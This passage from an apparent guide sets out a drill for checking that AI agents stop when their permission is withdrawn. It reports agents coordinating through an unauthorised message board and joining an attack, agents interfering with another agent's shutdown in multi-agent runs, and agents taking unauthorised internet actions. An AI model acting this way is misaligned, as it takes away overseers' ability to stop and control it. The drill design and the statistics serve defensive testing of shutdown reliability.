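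1. Give test agents several harmless, simulated jobs, including a queued message to a supplier and an account change that is due later.
2. Have one agent pass part of its work to another, with the same limits on what it may do.
3. Disconnect some of the test machines, then withdraw the agents' permission while the work is under way.
4. Check independent records to see whether the queued jobs stopped, the credentials no longer work and the delegated tasks ended.
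5. Reconnect the missing machines and check that they refuse the old work.

A green light on the dashboard isn't enough to pass, as Zhu and Wang's case of the queued message showed.

The test should run agents together, because they may behave differently in groups. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, according to Homeland Security Newswire. About 700 of them then joined the attack. In a separate experiment with 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express. This is a reason not to give an agent access to the controls that stop other agents, although the experiment took place in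 a controlled setting and doesn't show how often such interference would happen in a company.

One successful drill is also weak evidence that shutdown works reliably. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts an August report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That isn't a rate of failed shutdowns, but if shutdowns failed equally often, a single drill would miss the problem about 92% of the time. The company would need about 35 independent drills for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Simulated jobs make that many drills practical, and the company should repeat some of them whenever it adds a tool or lets an agent delegate to a new partner.
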